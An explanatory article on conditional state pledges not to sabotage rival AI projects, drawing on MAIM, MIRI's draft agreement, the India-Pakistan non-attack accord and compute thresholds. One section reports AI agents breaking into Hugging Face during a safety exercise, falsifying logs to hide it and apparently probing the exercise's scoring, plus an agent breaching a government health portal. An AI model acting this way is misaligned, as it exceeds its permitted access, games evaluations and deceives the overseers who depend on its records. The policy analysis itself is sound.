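# Conditional pledges not to sabotage a rival's AI projects while it keeps to development limits

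## What a conditional non-sabotage pledge is and who has proposed something like it

A conditional non-sabotage pledge is a state's promise not to attack a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) projects as long as the rival keeps to stated limits on developing AI. The idea draws on arms control and deterrence theory. It responds to a worry, which has grown since 2023, that a government may try to wreck a rival's project if it thinks the rival is close to building a decisive AI system. No government has made such a pledge, and no published text in English or Chinese appears to state one outright, though several proposals contain parts of it.

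A minimal version fits in one sentence:

> State A will not damage or disrupt State B's AI projects as long as State B uses no more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train any AI system. A joint inspection commission will determine whether State B is keeping to this limit. If the commission finds a breach and State B does not end it within 30 days, State A's promise lapses.

The wording is only an illustration, but any serious draft would need its four parts: a promise, limits, a judge and a consequence. In the opening clause, State A (the pledging state) promises not to commit sabotage, meaning deliberate damage to or disruption of an AI project by cyber, covert or military means. Spying alone does not count as sabotage, so A may continue it. The limits are the ceiling that State B (the limited state) must respect, and the commission judges whether it has. The consequence is that the promise lapses. This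 does not oblige A to attack anything, but returns it to its position before the promise, still bound by existing international law. In a mutual arrangement, B would make the same promise to A, and each state would be both pledging and limited.

Training produces an AI model by having computers process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Deployment is putting the finished model to use. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. The specimen pledge's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The pledge would therefore forbid B any training run about a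 quarter that size or larger, including a repeat of the one a Chinese company has already completed. A drafter could pick a far looser ceiling, or limit deployment, research or hardware instead.

Set beside the alternatives, the condition has a specific job.

| | If B keeps to the limits | If B breaks the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pledge | A has promised nothing | A has promised nothing |
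| Unconditional pledge | A has promised not to attack | A has promised not to attack |
| Conditional pledge | A has promised not to attack | A's promise can lapse |

A's promise depends on B's own conduct only in the bottom row. An unconditional pledge might calm a crisis, but it gives B no reason to hold back its AI program. With no pledge, B may guess that restraint will keep it safe, but that guess could be wrong.

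Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening a harm that outweighs the benefit of acting. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list what it requires in the case of AI. The threatening state needs red lines that it can monitor and has communicated clearly, and the ability and will to act on them. The threatened harm has to be large enough to matter, and the target has to weigh harms and benefits roughly as the threatener expects. Deterrence depends equally on assurance, which is not on their list. Assurance is the promise that a state that complies will not suffer the threatened attack. If A would bomb B's data centers whether or not B respected the ceiling, fear of bombing would give B no reason to respect it.

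A drafter also needs the concept of a first-strike incentive, which is what a state expects to gain by attacking now instead of waiting. In the AI case, this incentive comes mostly from fear of a rival's future power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether one country's AI lead could give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is technically attainable. But a government can act on the fear without proof, and Patell and Guest warn that a government that expected a rival to end its existence as a state might risk even nuclear war to prevent it. Limits that keep B well short of such an advantage would give A less to fear from waiting, while a pledge that restrained A but let B continue would give A more to fear.

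### Proposals that contain parts of the pledge

The idea of using force against data centers entered public debate in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published an essay in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wanted governments to bomb any data center that broke the moratorium, even in a country that had never signed it, and to accept the risk of war. Because the essay ties attacks to violations, a country that obeyed would presumably be safe from attack, but Yudkowsky did not promise this or work out who would certify that a country had obeyed.

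Two years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described such a threat as already existing between great powers. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. As Delaney restates their reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. They will therefore stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centers or physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training depends on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider sabotage relatively easy, so they expect the prospect of it to deter a bid for dominance before it starts.

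Their paper also advises states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, which is the nearest MAIM comes to a condition. If a government left acceptable projects alone and its rival knew where the boundary was, the rival would have the assurance that the specimen pledge offers. MAIM as proposed does not provide that assurance, because the trigger is an "aggressive bid" for dominance and each potential saboteur decides for itself what counts as one. B therefore cannot know in advance which training run would bring an attack. A conditional pledge would mainly add a written limit and a named judge to replace that private judgment.

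Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, came closer in May 2025, though they did so by posing questions. They describe a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which countries limit one another's AI capabilities by threatening to interfere. It needs no treaty, since each government restrains its own developers for fear of a rival's response. Interference could begin with cyberattacks or model poisoning and escalate to destroying data centers and chip supply chains. As precedents for sabotaging military technology, they cite Allied operations against the Nazi nuclear program and US cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean ones. None of those cases involved a promise to stop if the target complied with agreed limits, so they suggest the threat is plausible but don't test whether such a promise would work.

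The two researchers say they are very uncertain whether such a regime is likely or would be stable. Its weak point is that a state must detect and respond to dangerous work before its rival can secretly pass the permitted level. They call the time the rival needs to do this breakout time. A training run on many thousands of chips is conspicuous and comparatively easy to disrupt, but if a dangerous system needed only a little extra training of an existing model, a rival might not notice until it was too late.

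The remedies they suggest move the regime toward an agreement. Countries could grant each other monitoring rights, much as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights over one another's territory, or they could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip plants. They observe that with enough of these measures in place, mutual threats begin to look like a negotiated system for halting AI development. They then ask whether states should codify the red lines and the deterrence regime in international agreements. Elsewhere they list "credible non-aggression" among the mechanisms that might move countries from threats to a verified deal. Together, these two items come very close to a conditional non-sabotage pledge, but both appear in a list of about 400 research questions, and neither comes with draft wording.

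Barnett and Scher's agenda also gives a reason to tie the pledge to development limits and not just to peaceful intentions. They point out that even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither was seeking a decisive advantage, both might still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons and build systems that nobody could control. A non-aggression promise alone would not stop that race, but a pledge with a training ceiling would at least address it, provided each side accepted the ceiling for itself.

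In November 2025 a MIRI team that again included Barnett and Scher published specific terms. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China through an Executive Council. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research toward artificial superintelligence (ASI). Enforcement would begin with pressure such as export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the overview of the agreement then lists "Disrupt ASI development if needed."

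This draft agreement has the most complete set of parts of any proposal. It includes numerical limits, a body that could judge compliance, and sabotage as a possible consequence of a breach, with the procedure set out in its articles. The main components listed in its overview do not include a promise to leave a compliant state's projects alone. One can infer that promise, since a government would hardly accept limits if it expected to be attacked while keeping to them. But inference is a weak basis for assurance between two nuclear powers, so a drafter starting from this text would do well to state the promise explicitly. The team concedes that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

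Patell and Guest examine a promise by the state that is ahead in AI, in their case the United States, not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. They define a commitment as a pledge to take, or not take, some future action, and call it credible when adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. A conditional non-sabotage pledge can instead come from the state that is behind, which promises not to attack the leader's projects. Patell and Guest try to remove the fear that would prompt such an attack, and they expressly set aside the option of forgoing superintelligence altogether. The two promises could be combined in one bargain, in which the leader accepts limits and renounces conquest and the follower promises not to sabotage the leader's projects, but nobody seems to have drafted one.

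Their analysis also suggests that imperfect pledges could help. They think reassurance would probably fail if an adversary were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and abuse it. But real governments are less sure of both, so modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. The reassurance wouldn't have to last forever either, because the adversary might expect to catch up.

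The most recent major work in this literature, *Superpowers and AGI* (August 27, 2026), is about carrying out sabotage. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published it. Stokes recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match human performance across a wide variety of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the options he describes. One is to sabotage the leading state's systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls "the final option", missiles and bombs, the most dangerous.

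The article's headline makes this sound like a call for war, and the article reports that Stokes regards AGI as inevitable. CNAS says instead that he assumes AGI for the sake of analysis and makes no judgment about whether or when it will arrive. His options are contingency plans, but they set no limit within which China's projects would be safe. His nine recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and better tracking of AI inputs and performance thresholds, both of which a conditional pledge could use. None offers China immunity from attack in exchange for staying below such a threshold.

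### US-China talks at the end of 2026

Official diplomacy had not reached the subject of sabotage by then, at least in public. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed on two things concerning AI. The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so in these documents it does not mean the superhuman systems that MIRI wants to ban.)

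Such a channel could matter a good deal in a crisis, when one government needs to ask another whether a failure at a data center was an accident. But according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, the White House gave no start date. The two governments had also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each would hand over.

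Trump was blunter about limits on development, telling reporters after the summit that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open US work up to China. His position matters for any pledge with a training ceiling, because the leading state gives up the most by accepting a ceiling. The size of the lead is disputed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused unilaterally, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

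The leaders met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In a looser account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

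Trump's own remarks that week were mixed on AI regulation. According to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026), he announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they cost trillions of dollars in value. VOA reports that at the same summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may see no conflict between accepting bilateral rules and rejecting global ones. He did not identify a training run that either country would forgo.

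The November understanding concerns how armies use AI, so laboratories in either country would remain free to train models of any size. As the two governments have described them, neither it nor the September arrangement includes inspections, a body to rule on violations, or penalties. Even on military use, the November understanding is weaker in form than its predecessor, the November 2024 commitment in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes that commitment from a White House statement and reports that the official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed it.

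## Deciding what the promise covers

In the specimen pledge, State A promises not to "damage or disrupt" State B's AI projects. That wording is loose enough for A to evade. If A's hackers shut down a power plant that served both a data center and half a city, A could say that it had attacked the grid and not an AI project. If an ally bombed the data center using A's satellite images, A could say that its own forces had taken no part. The drafter has to specify which acts A gives up, at which sites, and how far A is responsible for what others do.

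The closest existing model is a 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The three-article text, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces as *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), bars each state from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly," any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other country. It does not limit either state's nuclear program, so it is not a conditional pledge, and it has no provisions on inspection, breach or withdrawal. But both governments have accepted this wording for more than three decades, and a drafter can borrow much of it.

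### Which acts A gives up

A promise that covered only missiles and bombs would be the easiest to check, since nobody can hide the destruction of a data center for long. But it would leave out the attacks B has most reason to expect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a saboteur who begins quietly, using bribed or blackmailed insiders to tamper with training data or with a model's internal numbers, called its weights, and hackers to degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. They put open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants next, and think military strikes would probably be unnecessary.

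The India-Pakistan wording doesn't cover these quieter methods well. If A ruined a training run by corrupting its data, every machine would remain intact, so A could argue that it had destroyed and damaged nothing. The text doesn't mention cyberattacks even on nuclear sites. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, suggests that the two governments add a separate ban on them, or at least agree that the existing one applies to digital attacks. An AI pledge should use verbs such as "disable" and "corrupt" from the start and mention data and model weights as well as buildings.

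If the pledge left out covert sabotage, B would have to assume that A intended to continue it. The argument for leaving it out is that B might never learn that A had broken its word, or might blame A for an ordinary software fault. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, which gives a saboteur cover. But secrecy sometimes fails. Stuxnet, the computer virus that hit Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2010, became public, and press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. A state that had signed a promise would have more to lose from that kind of exposure.

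Online spying is harder to separate from sabotage in practice than in theory, because a hacker who can read B's files can often alter them too. Mehmood raises the possibility that India and Pakistan might tolerate cyber espionage as long as it wasn't used to prepare a disruptive attack. A could draw the same line by promising not to plant code that could later disable B's systems. But B would still have trouble telling whether an intruder was there to spy or to prepare an attack.

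A ban on sabotage alone would permit the theft of model weights, because copying a model leaves the original working. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless put theft on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert attacks on training. Theft seems worth banning too, since A can estimate the size of B's training runs without a copy of the resulting model.

Electricity and chips create a different problem, because they reach B through facilities that also serve other people. The promise could cover cooling equipment, grid connections and any power plant that mainly supplies a protected site. Chip plants may be outside B. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced AI chips, and the India-Pakistan formula, which protects installations "in the other country," would not cover a plant in a third country. If B depends on foreign factories or data centers, the pledge has to cover them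 explicitly. It should also state that refusing to sell chips is not sabotage. Otherwise B could call an export control an attack on its supply, and export controls are among the first penalties that Scher and colleagues propose for a breach.

The pledge can also rule out threats to attack B while it keeps to the limits. It can't rule out threats to attack after a breach, because the chance of such an attack is part of B's reason to comply. The UN Security Council made a broader demand in 1981, when it condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor and told Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof."

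### Allies, proxies and companies

A state can promise not to help an independent ally attack, even though it cannot promise that the ally will hold back. In May 1998, for example, as Pakistan prepared to test nuclear weapons, it told India's envoy in Islamabad that it had intelligence of an attack on its nuclear sites, and it suspected Israel of involvement. India answered that it stood by the 1988 agreement, and Israel sent its own reassurances through UN and US channels. Israel was not bound by the agreement, but the ban on "encouraging or participating in" an attack would have forbidden India to join an Israeli raid or urge one on.

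An AI pledge could define help as providing bases, overflight rights, target data, malicious software or access to networks. Target data will cause the most argument, since allies share intelligence routinely and A may not know what an ally plans to do with it. One workable rule is that A breaks the promise if it hands over information knowing the ally intends to use it for sabotage. B would get more protection if A's main allies signed too.

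Sabotage by proxies is simpler to deal with. If A pays, equips or directs a hacking group, the group's sabotage counts as A's own. Without that rule, the promise would only shift sabotage to contractors.

Private companies are an intermediate case, especially in the United States, where companies, not the government, run the leading AI projects. A government can hardly guarantee that no employee or company will ever attack a foreign competitor. But it can make such attacks a crime, investigate them and help repair the damage, and the pledge should require it to do so. The pledge should also define "State B's AI projects" to include privately owned ones. Otherwise, A might claim that it had promised to spare only government laboratories.

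### Every site, listed sites or inspected sites

The broadest promise would protect every AI site in B, whether or not A knew about it. A's officers could not argue that a particular building fell outside the text. But B would gain no extra protection by disclosing where its computers are. The drafter would also need to define an AI site, since ordinary office computers can run AI software. The India-Pakistan text defines nuclear installations by type and contents, including stores that hold "significant quantities" of radioactive material. An AI pledge could define a site by a minimum number of advanced chips.

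If the promise covered only listed sites, both militaries would know exactly what to avoid, and B could decide how much to reveal. But the list could also help an attacker pick targets if relations collapsed. This matters less for large data centers, which satellites can see anyway, than for small or disguised sites.

Restricting the promise to inspected sites gives B the strongest reason to allow inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues lean toward this approach, writing that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspection and that more transparency would spare data centers that merely run consumer services. But every major power has computers it will never show a rival, such as those serving its intelligence agencies or nuclear forces. A promise limited to inspected sites would leave A free to attack these even if B were keeping every limit. If A attacked one, B might well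 take the attack for the start of a larger war.

### How the India-Pakistan list has worked

India and Pakistan deliberately chose a list without inspections. In the early 1980s Pakistan received repeated intelligence reports that India might bomb its enrichment plants, as Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor. Munir Ahmad Khan, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, warned his Indian counterpart in Vienna in 1983 that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's installations, and officials then put the promise into writing over three rounds of talks. According to Mehmood, the main dispute was over a clause on regular contacts to implement the agreement. India feared that Pakistan would use it to bring in mutual inspections. Pakistan denied this but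 gave up the clause to get an agreement.

Each government's remaining duty is to tell the other, every January 1, the latitude and longitude of "its nuclear installations and facilities." The word "all" does not appear, and Mehmood reads the article as letting each government leave out sites it wants to keep secret. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) likewise describes the lists as covering "at least a set" of each country's facilities. The only public lists, from 1999, also give imprecise coordinates. They omit seconds of arc, so by Mehmood's calculation they locate a site only to within a radius of three to six kilometers, an area of up to 113 square kilometers.

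The India-Pakistan agreement doesn't make clear whether it protects unlisted sites. Its first article forbids attacks on "any" nuclear installation, which suggests that the list is only for information. But when India announced the January 2026 exchange, its foreign ministry described the list as one of installations "covered under the agreement," according to The Tribune's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations*. That wording suggests that the promise protects only listed sites. According to Mehmood, the two governments have never settled whether attacking an unlisted site is legitimate.

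The agreement got its hardest test in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on May 7, and four days of drone, missile and air attacks followed. On the last night India hit at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad. The base shares a military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* notes that the division's offices are more than a kilometer from the base, and concludes that striking near nuclear-related facilities is different from trying to strike them.

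Kirana Hills is a harder case. Many analysts believe that Pakistan stores nuclear warheads in tunnels there, and many social media posts claimed that India had bombed them. An Indian air marshal denied it. Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programs, found no sign of a leak. This doesn't rule out a strike, since a bomb can hit a hillside without releasing radiation. In late May, the Stimson Center judged the evidence for a strike minimal.

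In July the satellite-image analyst Damien Symon published a picture from June that he said showed where an Indian weapon had hit the Kirana Hills. Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that he saw no damage to the tunnels, which were further away, and guessed that India had fired a warning shot. The headline claims much more than he found. Even if he is right about the impact, it is not clear that India broke the agreement. A warning shot at an empty slope is arguably not "aimed at" damaging an installation, and the public does not know whether Pakistan had listed the site. The agreement also has no procedure for settling the question. An AI pledge could avoid part of this problem if A promised not to strike at all within a set distance of each protected site.

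India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear sites again on January 1, 2026, for the 35th year running. *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative post written just after the 2025 fighting, credits the agreement with keeping those sites out of the war. It also cites each side's fear of radioactive fallout, some of it on its own territory. India had suspended a major water-sharing treaty with Pakistan in spring 2025, so it was not keeping agreements out of habit. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and fear of fallout or retaliation might have protected the sites without any agreement. The agreement probably added a clear boundary and a yearly occasion to confirm it.

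An AI pledge would lack some of this help. Wrecking a data center releases no radiation, and corrupting a training run need not physically hurt anyone. A would have less reason of its own to refrain from sabotage, so its restraint would depend more on the promise.

### Whether inspection should earn protection

The bombing that frightened Pakistan also started an argument about whether a state that accepts inspections should get protection in return. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted IAEA safeguards, the agency's checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the attack, found that Iraq deserved redress and called on Israel, which had not joined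 the treaty, to put its own facilities under safeguards.

The Council's legal ground was the UN Charter's ban on force, which protects a state whether or not it admits inspectors. But the Council also noted the IAEA's testimony that Iraq's safeguards had worked satisfactorily, and called the bombing a serious threat to the entire safeguards system. A government that opens its reactor to inspectors and is bombed anyway has less reason to open the next one. Iraq may have drawn that lesson, as Mehmood cites research suggesting that the strike accelerated Iraq's effort to get nuclear weapons.

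Diplomats spent the rest of the decade looking for a general rule. In October 1983, the General Conference of all IAEA member states declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear installations "must be explicitly prohibited" and urged governments to negotiate binding rules. It repeated the point in 1985 in the IAEA's *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks*. Another IAEA document that year declared that all states developing peaceful nuclear energy needed assurances against attack. The United States preferred something narrower. In the UN General Assembly in 1982, it proposed calling an attack on a peaceful installation a serious threat if it was "in violation of the Charter," which allowed for attacks that a government could defend as lawful. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, also discussed a worldwide ban, but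 Mehmood reports that neither it nor the IAEA produced one.

Any such ban needs a reason for sparing a site, and the texts of the period offer several. The 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in an IAEA conference paper, forbid attacks on nuclear power stations if the release of radiation could cause severe civilian losses. An unfinished reactor like Osirak would hardly qualify. The IAEA resolutions protect installations "devoted to peaceful purposes," so somebody has to judge the purpose, and safeguards are the obvious way to do that. India and Pakistan, which both stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, avoided the question by protecting both military and civilian sites.

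For AI, danger to civilians is a weak basis for the promise, and peaceful purpose is not much better, because the same model can write software for a hospital or an army. Compliance with the limits is a better basis, and inspection can establish it. However, Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor even though inspectors had been satisfied with Iraq. Inspection therefore protects B only if A has agreed beforehand to accept the inspectors' findings.

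The record also suggests a way to reward disclosure without abandoning hidden sites to attack. The promise could cover every site above a certain size, with a duty on B to list each one and a period in which to correct omissions:

> State A will not destroy, damage, disable or corrupt a protected site in State B, the data and models held there, or the power and cooling equipment that serves it. State A will not direct, pay or knowingly help anyone else to do so. Every site with more than [number] advanced AI chips is protected, whether finished or under construction. State B will list these sites every January and open them to the commission. If State A finds a site missing from the list, it will inform the commission, and the site will remain protected for 30 days while State B lists it and admits inspectors.

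The reference to construction follows a resolution that Iran brought to the IAEA conference in 1990, which covered nuclear installations "whether under construction or in operation." Large data centers take a long time to build, and without this wording A might attack one before the promise covered it. Secret military sites remain the hardest part of this draft. B would probably demand an exemption for a few of them, and A would then have to decide how many hidden chips it could tolerate.

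### When an AI agent breaks in and nobody ordered it

All of this assumes that a person decides to attack, which was not true of several break-ins in 2026. Some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and using websites, broke into computers they had no permission to enter. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

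Neither victim was a rival government's laboratory. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI developer instead, Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders from an American company covering their tracks, and it might reasonably have suspected Washington. The India-Pakistan test of what an action is "aimed at" would not have settled much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August 2026 that its main purpose seemed to be finding out how the exercise's scoring worked, but that would do little to reassure a laboratory that had just lost a training run.

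If the pledge treated every such intrusion as sabotage, one company's mistake could end it. If it excused every intrusion that no official had ordered, a government could attack and blame a runaway agent. A better test is what the state does once it finds out. For a mutual arrangement, the clause might read:

> Each state answers for the AI agents that its government operates, even when an agent exceeds its instructions. If any other AI agent from one state breaks into the other's AI projects, this is an incident and not sabotage, provided that no official ordered it, helped it or knowingly let it continue, and that the state takes four steps. First, it will stop the agent and notify the other state within 24 hours of learning of the intrusion. Second, within 14 days, it will give the commission records that the agent could not have altered. Third, it will ensure that whoever ran the agent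 deletes what it took and pays for the damage. Fourth, if the other state asks about a suspected intrusion, it will investigate and reply within seven days. A state learns of an intrusion when its government or the company running the agent does, and each state will require its companies to report intrusions immediately. After a third incident involving the same company within a year, the commission will presume that the state knowingly allowed it, unless the state shows otherwise. While the four steps continue, the injured state may block the agent on its own networks but will not attack the other state's AI projects in response.

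The deadlines are based on the July incident. The agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and the platform disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A 24-hour limit that began with the attack would have expired before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Seven days to answer an inquiry would have been barely enough.

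The reporting duty in paragraph 4 matches what Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA about the new US-China incident channel. He thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold is too high for a non-sabotage pledge, because an agent that quietly corrupted a rival's training data might cause no visible harm for months, and a rival that discovered the corruption could still decide the promise was worthless.

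The clause cannot prove that no official gave an order, because a government could pass on its instructions by word of mouth without leaving a trace in the agent's records. Paragraph 5 at least makes the excuse harder to use repeatedly. The records may be the bigger obstacle to agreement, since they would describe in detail how a company's best agents break into networks. Neither government would want its rival to have that information, so the commission should read the records and share only its findings.

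## Choosing limits the rival can be held to

State A's promise holds only while State B keeps to the limits, so both states need to know where the limits are. If A can't tell whether B has crossed one, it may decide that attacking is safer than trusting. A drafter can put any proposed limit to four tests:

- Can A see from outside whether B is keeping to it?
- Would B have to cross it before building anything dangerous, and early enough for A to respond?
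- Can the two states write it so precisely that they would agree on which acts cross it?
- Will it still mean the same thing in a few years?

The tests of visibility, timing and precision follow MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). On timing, it argues that a red line deters only if the rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing it. The test of lasting meaning matters more for AI than for most weapons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and an explosion of that size is as powerful today as it was then. But a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding better methods.

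None of the five main candidates passes every test.

| Limit on | Can A see it? | Does B cross it before the danger? | Is it precise? | Does it keep its meaning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Partly: A can find large sites but not see what the chips are doing | Yes, if the ceiling is low enough | Yes | No, as methods improve |
| Concentrations of chips | Large ones yes, small ones no | Yes, before training starts | Yes | No, as chips and methods improve |
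| Automated AI research | No | Only just | No | Yes |
| Measured capabilities | Not without access to the model | No, since testing follows training | Yes, for a given test | No, as models outgrow the tests |
| Deployment | Public release yes, internal use no | Not if internal use is the danger | Mostly | Yes |

The more precisely a limit is defined, the less closely it tends to match the danger it is meant to prevent. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway progress that people fear. Others worried that a line would come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. The sample was small and non-random, and the researchers disagreed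 about whether red lines were a good idea at all, but even the supporters saw these problems.

### Training compute and concentrations of chips

Scher and colleagues built their draft agreement around hardware. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve in advance any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could carry out smaller runs without telling anyone. The agreement would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose developers have published the weights.

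The draft also forbids any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. A country could keep far more chips inside monitored sites and continue running its existing AI services there.

The team calls these numbers best guesses. They would rather limit a model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training it. A developer can estimate beforehand how many operations the training will take, so the team uses that number as a stand-in.

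Even a ceiling in FLOP needs careful definitions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that drafters can limit either total operations or operations per second, and must specify which types of chip to track. Scher and colleagues limit total operations for training runs and rely mainly on operations per second for clusters. Many AI chips can perform about twice as many operations per second when they use shorter, less exact numbers. The draft counts each of those operations in full, so B could not halve its reported total by counting two as one.

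B might also stop a run just below the ceiling, declare the model finished, and start a new run on the same model. The pledge should therefore count all the training behind a model, including the training of any earlier model it builds on. The drafter will also have to decide whether to count the computation that one model uses to write training material for another. If the pledge leaves this out, B could shift a good deal of its computation into writing such material.

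A limit on chips takes effect earlier than a limit on training, because B has to assemble the chips first. MIRI's essay favors early limits of this kind, on advanced chip manufacturing or on the concentration of chips in data centers. A can detect large clusters of chips more easily than small ones. Scher and colleagues think a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

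The limit of 16 chips is therefore much stricter than A could check from outside. Negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect, as Scher and colleagues point out. An AI pledge could likewise set the limit at 1,000 or 10,000 chips, but B could then do much more in an unmonitored building.

The drafter can use the same number to fill the blank in the clause on protected sites.

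### How quickly B could cross the ceiling

The times below are illustrative and do not come from any proposal. They assume that each chip runs continuously at 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about half an H100's peak speed with standard 16-bit numbers. The time in seconds is the FLOP total divided by the number of chips and then by the assumed speed per chip.

| Chips | 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 10²³ FLOP (ceiling for existing models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ceiling for new models) |
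| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 5,000 | 67 minutes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |

Scher and colleagues assume the faster 8-bit format, so they calculate that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Either way, a secret cluster of that size is poorly suited to training a large new model. It is more useful for improving an existing one, since it would pass the lower ceiling within five months.

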